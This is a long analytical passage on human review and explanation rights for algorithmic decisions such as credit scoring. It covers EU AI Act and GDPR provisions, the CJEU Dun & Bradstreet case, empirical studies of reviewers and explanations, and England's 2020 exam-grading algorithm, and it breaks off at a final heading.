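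Green thinks a reviewer who can't do the job is worse than no reviewer, because the reviewer's presence makes an agency more comfortable adopting a doubtful system and gives the agency and its supplier someone to blame when the system fails. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

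Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer's risk score to help decide which hotline calls need investigation. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. This finding counts against Green's doubts about reviewers. It is better evidence than most laboratory experiments because the fault was real and the workers did not know they were in a test.

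However, besides seeing the score, these workers knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, so a score that made no sense stood out. A bank employee who sees only the score and the data behind it has nothing to compare them with. The case shows that some reviewers can catch errors, but it does not undermine Green's demand that each agency prove its own reviewers can.

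Later research also suggests that the value of a human reviewer depends on what that person can add. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve on the better one's results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As systems improve, reviewers who only repeat the system's task will more often make the result worse.

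*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court. Giving judges risk scores did not make their bail decisions more accurate, but leaving the decisions to the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This supports keeping the judge, but not the idea that reviewing a score improves a judge's decisions.

### Explanations and hidden bias

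An explanation might help reviewers if it shows them how the system went wrong. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people used a model to help them judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately biased the model against women. One version used the applicant's gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against her. The university was a *proxy* for gender, meaning a factor that stands in for another because the two usually go together.

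Each participant first saw ten applicants. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each factor counted for or against the applicant.

The charts helped people notice the bias when gender itself was on the chart, but not when the chart showed the university. In both versions, people who saw explanations agreed more with the model's biased predictions. Some therefore recognised that the model was unfair and followed it anyway.

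Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model gave favourable predictions to men and women much less evenly than a common standard allows. They also told some participants which universities had mostly female students. Participants who faced the proxy and knew both facts were more likely to recognise the bias, and they predicted repayment more often for the group it harmed.

The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and experienced loan officers might do better. But they would still have difficulty spotting bias through a proxy, because it is a pattern across many applicants and a reviewer normally sees one at a time. In a single file, "length of employment" looks like a sensible reason, even if the rule excludes far more women than men.

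A reviewer who notices bias may still fail to correct it. Goyal and colleagues describe earlier work in which explanations that showed a protected characteristic, such as gender, made people think the system less fair and overrule it more often, even when overruling it made the decisions less fair.

### Reviewers who would rather not know

Reviewers may also leave an explanation unread. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment in which the economist Alex Chan asked participants to act as loan officers and allocate a real, interest-free $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at these predictions and, in many versions of the experiment, at an explanation of how the system had reached them.

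About 80 per cent of participants looked at the predictions, but only about 45 per cent looked at the explanations when they had the choice. Participants who earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid were more likely than others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation, especially if they had heard that the explanation might involve race and gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to checks for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

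People who stood to profit from the prediction seem to have avoided learning that it might be discriminatory, because they would then have had to choose between fairness and their bonus. Laziness can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, which almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details.

A second experiment, which did not involve fairness, found a more innocent mistake. An AI system had labelled a loan high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

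This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, the participant now knew the label was unreliable. If something else had caused it, the new fact did not address the reason for the label. Only the explanation could show which was true. Yet the amount participants would pay for it fell by 25.6 per cent, presumably because they thought they already had the answer. It rose only when the researchers led them through this reasoning, by 23.7 per cent.

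A reviewer who has phoned an applicant has information the system lacks, but she needs the system's explanation to work out whether it matters to the decision.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

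- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

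This deals with part of Green's criticism, since the law recognises that people trust machines too much and does not count a powerless employee as an overseer. But Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers must be *able* to do. It does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch or require a test of whether they catch any. A regulator might demand evidence that they do, on the ground that oversight has to be effective, but the Article does not explicitly require it.

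Being aware of bias also does little to correct for it. Goyal and colleagues' participants often knew that the model was biased against women and still agreed with it more when it came with an explanation. Specific information about how the model treated each group helped with the hidden bias, so the duty to let overseers understand a system's limits may do more good than the duty to remind them of their own limits.

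### More than a signature

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result without having to persuade the department that runs the system. Workers in Allegheny County sometimes needed a supervisor's approval and still overruled wrong scores, so requiring approval need not prevent corrections, but each extra step makes it easier to agree with the system than to overrule it. Authority is also the only condition that affected people seem to notice.

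Customers don't seem to notice how long a reviewer spends on their case. A reviewer who has to handle 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is enough to read the score and the main reasons but not to phone an employer. Chen and colleagues' participants were as satisfied with a brief review as with a thorough one, so a bank can't rely on customers' ratings to find out that its reviewers are rushed.

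The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. In the worked example, they would find the typing mistake by checking a payslip or calling the applicant, but never by rereading the file. To detect bias through proxies, the reviewer needs evidence of how the system treats whole groups. Chan's second experiment suggests that reviewers may also need training to see how their own knowledge is relevant to the system's reasons.

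Finally, a reviewer must be able to disagree with the AI without being penalized. This is hard to arrange at a bank, where wrongful approvals are easier to see than wrongful refusals. If the reviewer overrules a refusal and the borrower defaults, the loss appears in the accounts next to her name. If she upholds a wrongful refusal, nothing appears, because an applicant who never got the loan can't show that he would have repaid it. A bonus for repaid loans makes this worse, but even on a fixed salary she is safer agreeing with a refusal unless the bank also looks for applicants it should have accepted.

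## A refused phone contract and the right to challenge

If a reviewer is safer agreeing with a refusal, the applicant has to argue against it herself. European Union law gives her some rights to help her do this, and a leading case on what those rights mean began with a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes what followed.

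CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the company reached its prediction. The court found that the company had broken the law by not explaining the logic, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't.

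CK had won, but the company sent her no further information. When she asked Vienna's city council to enforce the decision, it refused because it thought the company had already done enough. So she took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
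- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, as when everyone in their thirties counts alike.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

There was reason for doubt, because the information CK had received, including the score, indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The company may have sent her one score and the phone operator another, or calculated the two in different ways.

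This contradiction was the most useful thing CK had. If the company had sent her a mediocre score with the same sentence about equal weighting, she would have had much less reason to suspect the explanation. The city council, which had less at stake, accepted the explanation despite the contradiction. The Austrian courts found fault with the explanation, and the CJEU was not asked to decide whether CK was in fact a bad risk.

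### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

In 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what counts as "meaningful information" under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK first won in court.

The judges first compared the wording in different languages. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the English word "meaningful" can mean valuable or easy to understand. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to meet all of them. For the "logic involved", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. CK could therefore demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

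The word "actually" rules out general information about scoring, such as Deutsche Kreditbank sent its rejected customer, because it does not explain what happened to one person's data. It also rules out an account of a calculation that played no part in the refusal. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the result that counted against CK, and why that result differed from the one it had sent her. If the two differed because the company had never shown her the profile it made for the phone operator, she was entitled to see that profile.

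The judges also held that a company can't meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The home loan formula in the earlier example is short enough to work through by hand, but one with several hundred terms would be useless to most people. If sending it were enough, a company could comply without helping them understand the decision. A company also can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated.

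The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test for a sufficient explanation as whether the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can leave out the change that would expose a mistake.

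The GDPR partly remedies this. Article 15 also gives people a right to a copy of their data, and the judges noted that this is the right to use to check whether the data are correct. A refused applicant in Europe should therefore ask for her data as well as an explanation. With both, the woman in the loan example would have seen that the bank had the wrong number of years in her job, whatever advice it gave her.

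CK also had to worry about whether the score had been calculated correctly. The expert's list would have let her, or somebody helping her, recalculate it. An explanation short enough for most people to understand may not include enough detail for that. The judges did not forbid companies to provide the formula along with a plain explanation, but they did not require companies to provide everything on the expert's list.

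### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed case by case. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest in seeing it against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much to pass on. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

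An authority can't allow the company to withhold everything, but it could, for example, keep the exact weights secret and let CK know that her address had counted heavily against her.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weights, and calls the ruling a first step. The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority could use this closed inspection to check that the company's explanation was accurate. The CJEU explained how to decide what CK may see, but did not expressly require anyone to run her data through the formula and compare the result with the explanation. An official with the data and the formula could do so in an afternoon. Without that check, the person has to trust the company's account of what it "actually applied".

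### When a person takes the final decision

CK's right to an explanation depends on another part of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if it needs to for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her

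- have a human intervene;
- give her point of view;
- contest the decision.

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to help people use these rights.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22, which may not apply if an employee reads the score before refusing. The CJEU narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring, so producing a score can itself count as the automated decision. Otherwise the scoring company could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the phone operator could argue that it had not calculated the score. But a bank that does its own scoring and has an employee consider each case may still fall outside the rule.

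In some of these cases, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes software for credit scoring, hiring, education and migration.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
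|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that rest solely on automated processing | Those based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing of the data, such as Dun & Bradstreet | Whoever used the system to decide, such as the phone operator |
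| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to human intervention and to contest | Yes, for decisions based on a contract or consent | None in the Article itself |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use will be for decisions in which a human takes part. A refused borrower could ask what role the score played in the employee's decision. If the bank admits that the employee always follows the score, she learns that the human review does not change the outcome. But the bank might reply that the employee "considered the score together with your income", and the courts would have to decide whether that answer gives the main elements of the decision.

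The right entitles her to an explanation but not to a review of her case. It also covers only AI systems, so it might not cover a scorecard whose points a bank employee set by hand. The GDPR would still apply if the bank used that scorecard automatically.

### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The EU AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, under its *Article 113*. Nine days earlier, the EU published amendments that postponed some of the Act's most important parts. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites reasons including late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

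The postponed sections define which systems are high-risk and set out what their makers and users must do, including the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and hiring software. A bank therefore has until then to find competent overseers. For AI that is part of a regulated product, the date is 2 August 2028.

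Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. *SRD Rechtsanwälte's Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by a German law firm, stresses that the general date still applies and that only the dates for particular duties and types of system have changed. On that reading, people have been able to demand explanations under Article 86 since August 2026. The article refers to the list in Annex III, so they can check whether the list covers the system.

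The opposite reading is also reasonable. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, is in the postponed part. If no credit scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027, the right can't apply to one until then. The question is unsettled, so an applicant can't count on a court to make the company answer, though she loses little by asking now.

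According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), high-risk systems that were lawfully on the market before the new date are exempt from the additional obligations until their design changes significantly. If this exemption extends to Article 86, a lender could keep using its old model without having to explain its decisions under the Act, even after 2027.

None of this changes the GDPR, because the regulation amends only the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery. But in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the new wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would make fully automated refusals easier to justify, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

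### What people had when they won

Even with a court decision in her favour, CK lacked what she needed to challenge the refusal. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined how common this is. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, credit, housing, health care and criminal justice, and recorded whether the challengers had access to evidence about the system.

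Full access meant the challengers had the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or enough similar cases for comparison. Partial access meant they had the outputs or could work out a pattern from aggregate data. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment or injunction for them, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate among resolved cases |
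|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The only success without access was a Californian unemployment benefits case, in which the state reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry. The best-known failure is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge use a risk score in sentencing although the defendant could not check how its secret formula weighed his information. By contrast, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won $365,000 from iTutorGroup because it could compare results across many applicants and see that the software rejected older ones.

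People with access to evidence succeeded about as often with a detailed explanation (34 of 36 cases) as with none (33 of 35). All four cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

Stewart warns, with good reason, against concluding from this that getting evidence helps people win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never reach a court. Others get the evidence, find nothing wrong and drop the case. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a complaint already looks strong, in which case the strength of the complaint explains both the access to evidence and the win.

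Stewart's choice of cases makes this worse. For enforcement by American agencies, he included consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000. He counts nearly the same outcomes as success, so an unsuccessful investigation was unlikely to enter the sample. That alone could push the success rate with access above 90 per cent.

Another weakness is that one person, Stewart, did all the coding. He coded 50 cases again after two weeks and reached the same verdict on access in 47, but this measures only his own consistency. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if people could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims were general. People with specific claims would probably do better regardless of their access.

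The paper also appears to contain mistakes. Its first table lists 11 resolved cases without access, but its second lists 13. Six cases against internet platforms all failed despite full access. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But in one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court decided that Twitter had not aided terrorists, without ruling on Section 230.

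The open cases also matter, since they make up 17 of the 28 cases without access. If all 17 succeeded and every open case with access failed, the success rates would be 64 per cent without access and 72 per cent with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much of the gap depends on undecided cases.

Stewart's more modest point still stands, which is that a case should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the person never saw any. This is an argument about fairness, so it doesn't depend on how many more people would win if they saw the evidence. The platform cases also illustrate that evidence doesn't help if the law does not recognise the complaint.

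### Why a true explanation may not prove anything

Freiesleben and colleagues give a theoretical reason why explanations are weak evidence. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and shows her a counterfactual in which someone almost identical to her, with a slightly smaller loan, is approved. She may think that such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank is wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be approving the other person rather than refusing her.

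They call such a decision *somewhere contestable*. Let *x* be an applicant's features, *d*(*x*) the decision that the true probability of repayment would justify, and *d̂*(*x*) the decision the model makes. Her refusal is wrong (epistemically incorrect) if *d̂*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*) for her own features. For it to be somewhere contestable, the two need only differ for some set of features close to hers. Most models make errors somewhere, so being somewhere contestable is a poor reason to reverse her particular refusal.

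Her intuition may also be mistaken. Any threshold separates people who are nearly the same, and a lender is right to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign.

Feature explanations have a similar problem. A common method called LIME tests a model on many cases close to the applicant's and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose the formula implies that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved her chances. That looks absurd, and if larger loans are riskier, the model's estimates must be wrong for some cases close to hers, though the errors might be too small to change anyone's decision.

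Other kinds of evidence can give the applicant a stronger challenge. If she proves that her file is wrong and the model approves her with the correct data, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. She may also have relevant facts that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce earlier drafts and notes. They prove that ideal predictions based on more information lead to no more wrong decisions on average than predictions based on less. In practice the bank has no model that covers her new facts, so she has to persuade somebody, and the matter usually ends in negotiation.

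The last kind of evidence is disagreement between models. A bank that trains its model again with different arbitrary settings may get one that is just as accurate overall but reaches a different decision about her. If *q* is the share of equally good models that would approve her, then

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

Suppose 30 of 100 such models approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are wrong. Either way, assuming her data are correct, the chance of picking a wrong model is at least 30 per cent.

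The 30 per cent helps her less than it seems to, because it is the bank's risk before it picks a model, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If she should not get the loan, the bank's model was one of the 70 that got it right. The disagreement between models shows that luck played a part in her refusal, which is a good reason for a person to review her case but hardly a reason to grant the loan.

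### Enough for a review, or enough to win

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they require only evidence strong enough to start a review, not evidence strong enough to reverse the decision. Some counterfactuals easily meet that standard. Kenji would have been hired if he were white, and he needs little more than that to demand a review.

Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision meets the bank's own standards, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Counterfactuals can expose a forbidden reason, but they are much worse at showing that a permitted reason led to the wrong answer.

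Even a discrimination case often needs more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It helps him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also has to show that his illness lowered the result and that it didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant with the same result and explanation might have no case if his illness had affected his work.

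In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern generally makes sense. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If he learns that the prediction depends on his diet, he can argue that he is one of the few people the model gets wrong. To make this argument, he would need the hospital to mention his diet, and he would need to know a fair amount of medicine.

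For plain errors in the data, Huang and Grote would simply show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves, which he calls counterfactual interrogation, because an organisation can choose the explanations that suit it. Within 30 days of a decision against them, people could ask for access to a copy of the model that made it. They could then change their details up to 50 times and see how the score changed, without seeing how the model works inside.

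He gives the example of Maria, who is 58. A hiring system scores her at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and gets 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, but the employer still has a chance to justify the difference, as it must, and might argue that recent training matters for the job.

A change in the score would be grounds for an appeal in any of these cases:

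- it turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse;
- it moves the person by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves someone already close to the threshold by more than 5 points;
- at least three changes together fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The exact figures are proposals that a regulator could adjust. A test like this would have helped CK, because she could have entered her own data and seen whether the system returned the very good score or the bad one.

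Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, as do Freiesleben and colleagues, who say the GDPR arguably already gives people such access. The CJEU allowed a company to explain how different data would have changed the result, but did not require it to let the person choose which data to change.

Stewart expects the cost to be low. Americans dispute about 8 million credit report entries a year, or 4 for every 100 of the 200 million people who use credit. Each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. If refused applicants asked for a test at the same rate, a lender with 10,000 refusals a year would get 400 requests and pay $2,000 to $4,000.

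This estimate is probably too low. The 4 per cent is a share of all credit users, and people who have just been refused a loan have more reason to complain. The cost per dispute covers handling paperwork but not building a test site or keeping every old version of a model working. Stewart estimates the total at less than a tenth of the cost of deploying a system, but that figure is also extrapolated from existing complaint procedures.

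The limit of 50 questions should stop people from reconstructing a complicated model, but not a simple one. The home loan formula has three weights, so four well-chosen questions would reveal all of it. Huang and Grote add that answers can leak information about other people whose data went into a model, which is another reason for a limit. But the fewer questions people can ask, the less likely they are to find what they need.

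Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test questions differently.

The largest cost may be helping people make a challenge. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with a headache who doesn't know which of his habits are relevant until a doctor asks. They recommend case workers who know the system and the law, and Stewart recommends publicly funded testing services. Without such help, the right would mostly benefit people who already know how to dispute a bank's decision.

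### Does anyone owe people an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation in 2022. As Huang and Grote describe it, her argument rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy. Because institutions make decisions that shape people's lives, people need to understand the rules well enough to plan around them, and they need to be able to object when a decision about them is wrong. They can do neither without knowing why the institution decided as it did, so it owes them an explanation. She also suggested the case workers.

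Grote and Paulo (2025) reply that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. They would rather have independent bodies check that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right altogether because it would hold algorithms to a standard of openness that companies, governments and even scientists do not meet.

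The comparison with medicine is useful for judging whether a model works in general, since most patients don't understand their pills and don't need to. But a regulator who approves a model that is right 95 per cent of the time can't know that Yaojun is in the other 5 per cent, and only Behm knew what his former employers had written about him. An institution won't find out these things unless it hears from the people affected. Grote and Paulo seem right that an explanation alone often won't be enough for a layperson, but that is an argument for giving people help as well as an explanation.

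The complaint about a double standard is harder to dismiss, since few rejected borrowers ever learned what a loan officer was really thinking. Stewart answers that algorithms differ from officials in relevant ways. A lawyer can question an official under oath but can't cross-examine a program. But anyone with access can run the program again with one fact changed, which is impossible with an official. A flaw in one program can also affect thousands of people in the same way. These are reasons to demand more of algorithms where testing is easy, but officials should still have to account for their decisions.

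If people are owed reasons so that they can defend themselves, as Vredenburgh argues, then they are owed an explanation they can check. A clear explanation that they can't check is not enough, even if they are content with it. Dun & Bradstreet's sentence about equal weighting was easy enough to understand, but CK could not use it to find out why she had been refused.

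## England's 2020 exam grades and a published method that people rejected

Dun & Bradstreet kept its method secret, but Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, published a 319-page report in August 2020 on the statistical model behind that summer's grades. Four days later the government dropped the model.

The grades were for A levels, the exams that students in England usually take at 18 and that universities use to choose applicants. They run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. In March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that Ofqual had advised holding the exams with social distancing, according to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). The education secretary asked for calculated grades instead, and wanted national results to be similar to those of earlier years.

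Ofqual asked teachers to say what grade each student would most likely have got, and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers put 37.7 per cent of results at A or above, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, although every year some students have a bad day.

### How the model set a grade

The full account is in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In larger classes, the teachers' grades played no part. The model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, and the exam boards gave these out in the order of the teachers' ranking. For each grade, the predicted share of students who reach it is

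*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of students at the school who reached that grade over the previous three years. The other terms adjust for ability, using GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16. Based on national patterns, *q* is the share of this year's students predicted to reach the grade given their GCSE results, and *p* is the same prediction for the earlier groups. The term *r* is the share of students with a GCSE record, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower, so the adjustment counts for less when some students have no record.

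Suppose a school enters 20 students for a subject every year. Over the past three years, one student in ten has got a B and nobody has done better. This year's group has the same GCSE results as earlier groups, so *q* equals *p* and the model predicts two Bs and nothing higher. One student has improved a lot since her GCSEs. Her teachers give her an A* and rank her first, but she gets a B. A perfect mock exam couldn't have changed this, because it could only have put her first in the ranking, where she already was.

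Better GCSEs would have helped a little. In Ofqual's sample figures, a student in the top tenth at GCSE has a 78.6 per cent chance of at least an A and a 36.1 per cent chance of an A*. For someone in the fifth tenth, the chances are 6.7 and 0.5 per cent. If she belongs to the top tenth and takes the place of a student in the fifth, the prediction for the class rises by 0.72 of a student at A or above and 0.36 of a student at A*. Rounded to whole students, that makes one A and no A*. (A last step, left out here, moved some students near a grade boundary to bring national totals into line.)

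Past results don't reliably predict the grades of a class of three, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It calculated the harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the smaller figure, of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the past data. If the mean was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model used only the statistics, and in between it blended the two. For example, a school with 6 students in 2020 and 18 over the previous three years had a harmonic mean of 9, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 60 per cent.

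### Four days in August

Students got their results on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. Results were still slightly better than in 2019, with 27.6 per cent of grades at A or above. The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer* describes the protests and public outcry that followed.

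Scotland had already abandoned a similar model, and the education secretary had responded by promising that students in England could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual doubted that calling a mock exam "valid" meant anything, since schools run mocks as they like, but it published rules for these appeals at about three on Saturday afternoon. The education secretary phoned that evening to object, Ofqual's board met at about ten, and Ofqual took the rules down that night. On Sunday Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades. The government announced the decision four days after results day, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that students received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

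### What students asked for

Taylor's *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* gives the fullest official account of the complaints. He writes that students who could reasonably hope for a grade would not accept a lower one based on rankings and statistics when they had never had the chance to sit the exam. He concludes that "a 'better' algorithm would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable". That conclusion suits the people who designed the algorithm, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also dropped similar models, which supports it.

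Students also needed an appeal they could use. Ofqual had expected some absurd results, particularly for strong students at schools with weak records, like the one in the example. Taylor puts these at about 0.2 per cent of grades, which would be some 1,400 at A level. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of these grades to change, so it relied on appeals to correct them and considered contacting the students likely to be affected on results day. But it had no settled rules for mock exam appeals that weekend, while universities were already deciding whom to admit. Students could also sit exams in the autumn, but by then many would have missed their university place.

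The government finally gave students the result they wanted, without assessing anyone individually or hearing any appeals.

### A public method and a private result

Ofqual had tried to be open. It consulted on its aims for the statistical adjustment, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed with them. Before results day it released a short film and a factsheet, but Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) says that the precise details would come only with the results. Robert Halfon (2020), who chaired the committee, points out that MPs had asked on 7 July for immediate publication so that the public could examine the model. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted in Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*, blames a "lack of transparency around the process" for distressing thousands of students.

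The case is not a clean test of transparency, because people knew the outline of the method but could not check the details until the grades had arrived. Earlier publication might have led Ofqual to change the model. It seems less likely that it would have reconciled students to their grades, since people had approved of the aims and objected only when they saw their own results. In Esch and colleagues' experiment, too, describing a system made no overall difference to ratings.

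A method can be public without justifying any particular result. From Ofqual's report, the student in the example could work out that she got a B because no As were available at her school. This explanation is faithful, but it is no evidence that she would have got a B in the exam. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) gave the answer "We will never know" to students who thought they would have done better.

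Taylor's example to MPs explains the difficulty better than the report does. If 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, about 200 of them would get a B in a normal year's exam. To keep national results steady, the model therefore had to give 200 of them a B, even though each of those students could correctly say that she would probably have got an A.

The arithmetic supports her. Suppose the rankings don't show which 200 students would have slipped to a B. If everyone gets an A, 800 grades are right. If 800 students get an A and 200 get a B, then 640 of the As and 40 of the Bs are right, for a total of 680. The second method gets the national total right but makes 120 more mistakes in individual grades.

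### Did the complaints track real faults?

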